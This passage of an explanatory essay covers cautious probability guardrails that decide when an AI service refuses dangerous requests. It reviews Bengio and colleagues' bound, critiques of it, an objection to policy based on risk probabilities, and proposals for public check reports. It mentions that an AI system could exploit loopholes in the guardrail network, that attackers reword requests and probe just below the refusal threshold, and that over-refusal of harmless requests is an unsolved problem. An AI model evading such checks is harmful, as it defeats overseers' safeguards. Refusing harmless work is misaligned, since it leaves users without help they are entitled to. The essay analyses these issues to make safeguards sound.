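| 1 | 60% | 100% | 0.001 |
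| 2 | 28% | 32% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 10 |

The weighted average is 0.7 in a million, so the service would answer if it used an ordinary predictor. If α is 5%, the cautious rule keeps the top three theories and uses 5 in a million, so the service refuses. If α is 1%, the rule keeps all four and uses 10 in a million.

Let w be the true theory's starting weight and δ the chance of failure that the company accepts. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate is never below the true risk, for any request at any time. The data don't have to be independent. The proof works because the true theory produced the data, so its weight is unlikely to collapse. With probability at least 1 − δ, that weight never falls below δ × w, which is enough to keep the theory on the list. (They also prove a simpler bound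 for independent data, but it holds only after "enough" data, and the proof doesn't say how much that is.)

With α at 5%, the guarantee reaches 90% only if the true theory started with more than half of all the weight. If it started with one-thousandth of the weight, which seems generous for a complete theory of the world, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below one in 20,000. Many strange theories would then stay on the list, and the most alarming of them would determine whether a request is refused.

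Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simple simulated game. A program repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain payoffs, and an unusually high payoff caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one using the ordinary average. With a large α, the estimates were usually too high overall but too low for the dangerous options, so checking only how often the bound held would have missed these underestimates.

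Excessive caution is an unsolved problem. Some simple theories may fit the data, however much is collected, and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One idea is for the system to learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't on the original list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned critique, argues that checking whether the true theory is on the list would mean checking that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict harm, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight can instead concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can fit almost all the data closely and still be wrong about rare attacks, so this doesn't restore the guarantee.

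If the assumptions held and a computer could do the calculation exactly, the company wouldn't need to count attacks to check whether its estimates were too low, or use tests on ordinary questions to set a safety margin. It would still have to define the harm and measure how many harmless requests it refuses. In a real system, a neural network would only approximate the calculation. Bengio expects more computing power to bring the approximation closer to the exact answer, but says the network may also have loopholes that another AI system could learn to exploit. The tester would therefore still need the reworded requests and the questions whose outcomes become known. If events with a cautious estimate of 1% happened 3% of the time on a large set of ordinary questions, the assumptions or the calculation would have to be wrong.

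### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to basing any public decision on such probability estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they consider current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that forecasters can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to past cases, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by offering their own judgment. Car insurers have plenty of past cases, and astronomers who estimate the risk of an asteroid impact have physics. Forecasters estimating the risk of human extinction from AI have neither, so their published figures are judgments, even though they look like measurements. Governments owe the public an explanation when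 they restrict people's freedom, and they can't give one by citing a number that nobody can explain.

They object to estimates of extinction risk, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. The objection therefore doesn't directly apply to a company that chooses its own refusal threshold. It would apply if a law fixed the threshold at one in a million, or if the company used its estimates to persuade a regulator that the service was safe. It also has some force for a chemist whose request the service refused because of an estimate the company can't explain to her.

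The company has to decide how to handle requests even when its estimate is only partly checked, and answering every request also relies on a judgment about risk, even if nobody writes it down. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an Astral Codex Ten post, defends giving probabilities to events that don't repeat, and *how do we make uncertainty usable* points out that other areas of life have systems for handling subjective probabilities. But having to decide doesn't mean the company should base its decision on a probability. It could instead refuse requests on a published list of subjects, which customers would find easier to understand and challenge. Such a list would miss dangerous requests on ordinary subjects, though, and someone would still have to judge which subjects belong on it.

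The predictor may rank requests correctly even if its probabilities are wrong, for example if every estimate is too low by the same factor. The company could then refuse the riskiest 2,000 requests each year without relying on any particular probability. Specialists could test the ranking by comparing pairs of requests. But the company can't use the ranking alone to decide whether to refuse 2,000 requests or 200,000, and a fixed quota would let more dangerous requests through in a year with more attackers. Errors also differ between subjects. If the predictor underestimates attacks on power grids a hundredfold and chemical attacks only twofold, the ranking will be wrong too.

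The best-supported reply is that a tester can partly validate the estimates by scoring the predictor on smaller harms and proxy events, such as plots, frauds and outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat similarity to past cases as a matter of degree. An attack that kills 1,000 people has some precedents, unlike extinction. The validation is weaker for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, and for both, some links would still rest on judgment.

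A partly checked estimate with a safety margin is therefore a reasonable basis for a company's own refusals, especially if customers can appeal to a person, but a poor basis for a law that names a single probability. A law could instead require companies to carry out the checks and publish the results, a requirement that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate being right.

### Public reports and repeated checks

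A public report of the checks should let an outsider work out how far the company is relying on untested numbers. It should state:

- the exact harm predicate, who resolves it and by what rules
- which version of the predictor the tester checked, and whether the tester was independent
- the number of test questions, expected events and observed events in each power of ten, with intervals
- the lowest probability that the tests covered, next to the refusal threshold
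- the tolerated risk, the safety margin and the reasons for both
- the proxy events, with the linking probabilities and who estimated them
- how many requests the service refused, and how many of those the specialists considered harmless
- annulled questions, failed checks and near misses

The report shouldn't include the wording of requests that got past the predictor, or the secret questions the tester plans to reuse. The company can give those to an outside reviewer.

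The results apply only to the predictor and the world that the tester examined. The company should decide in advance which changes will require repeating the checks.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the predictor | All the checks, with new secret questions |
| A new model writes the answers, or the existing one gains a capability | The estimate of how often an answer gets an attacker past an obstacle, and the expert review |
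| Police stop a plot that used an answer | The estimates for that request and similar ones, and the count of plots |
| Outside safeguards weaken | The linking probabilities that assumed those safeguards |
| Requests pile up just below the threshold | The tests with reworded requests, since someone may be probing the predictor |

Repeating the checks may take months. In the meantime, the company could use a larger margin, such as a factor of 100, and refuse requests with an estimated probability of harm above one in 100 million. It should also define a near miss before one happens, because afterwards it will have a strong incentive to argue that the plot would never have worked.
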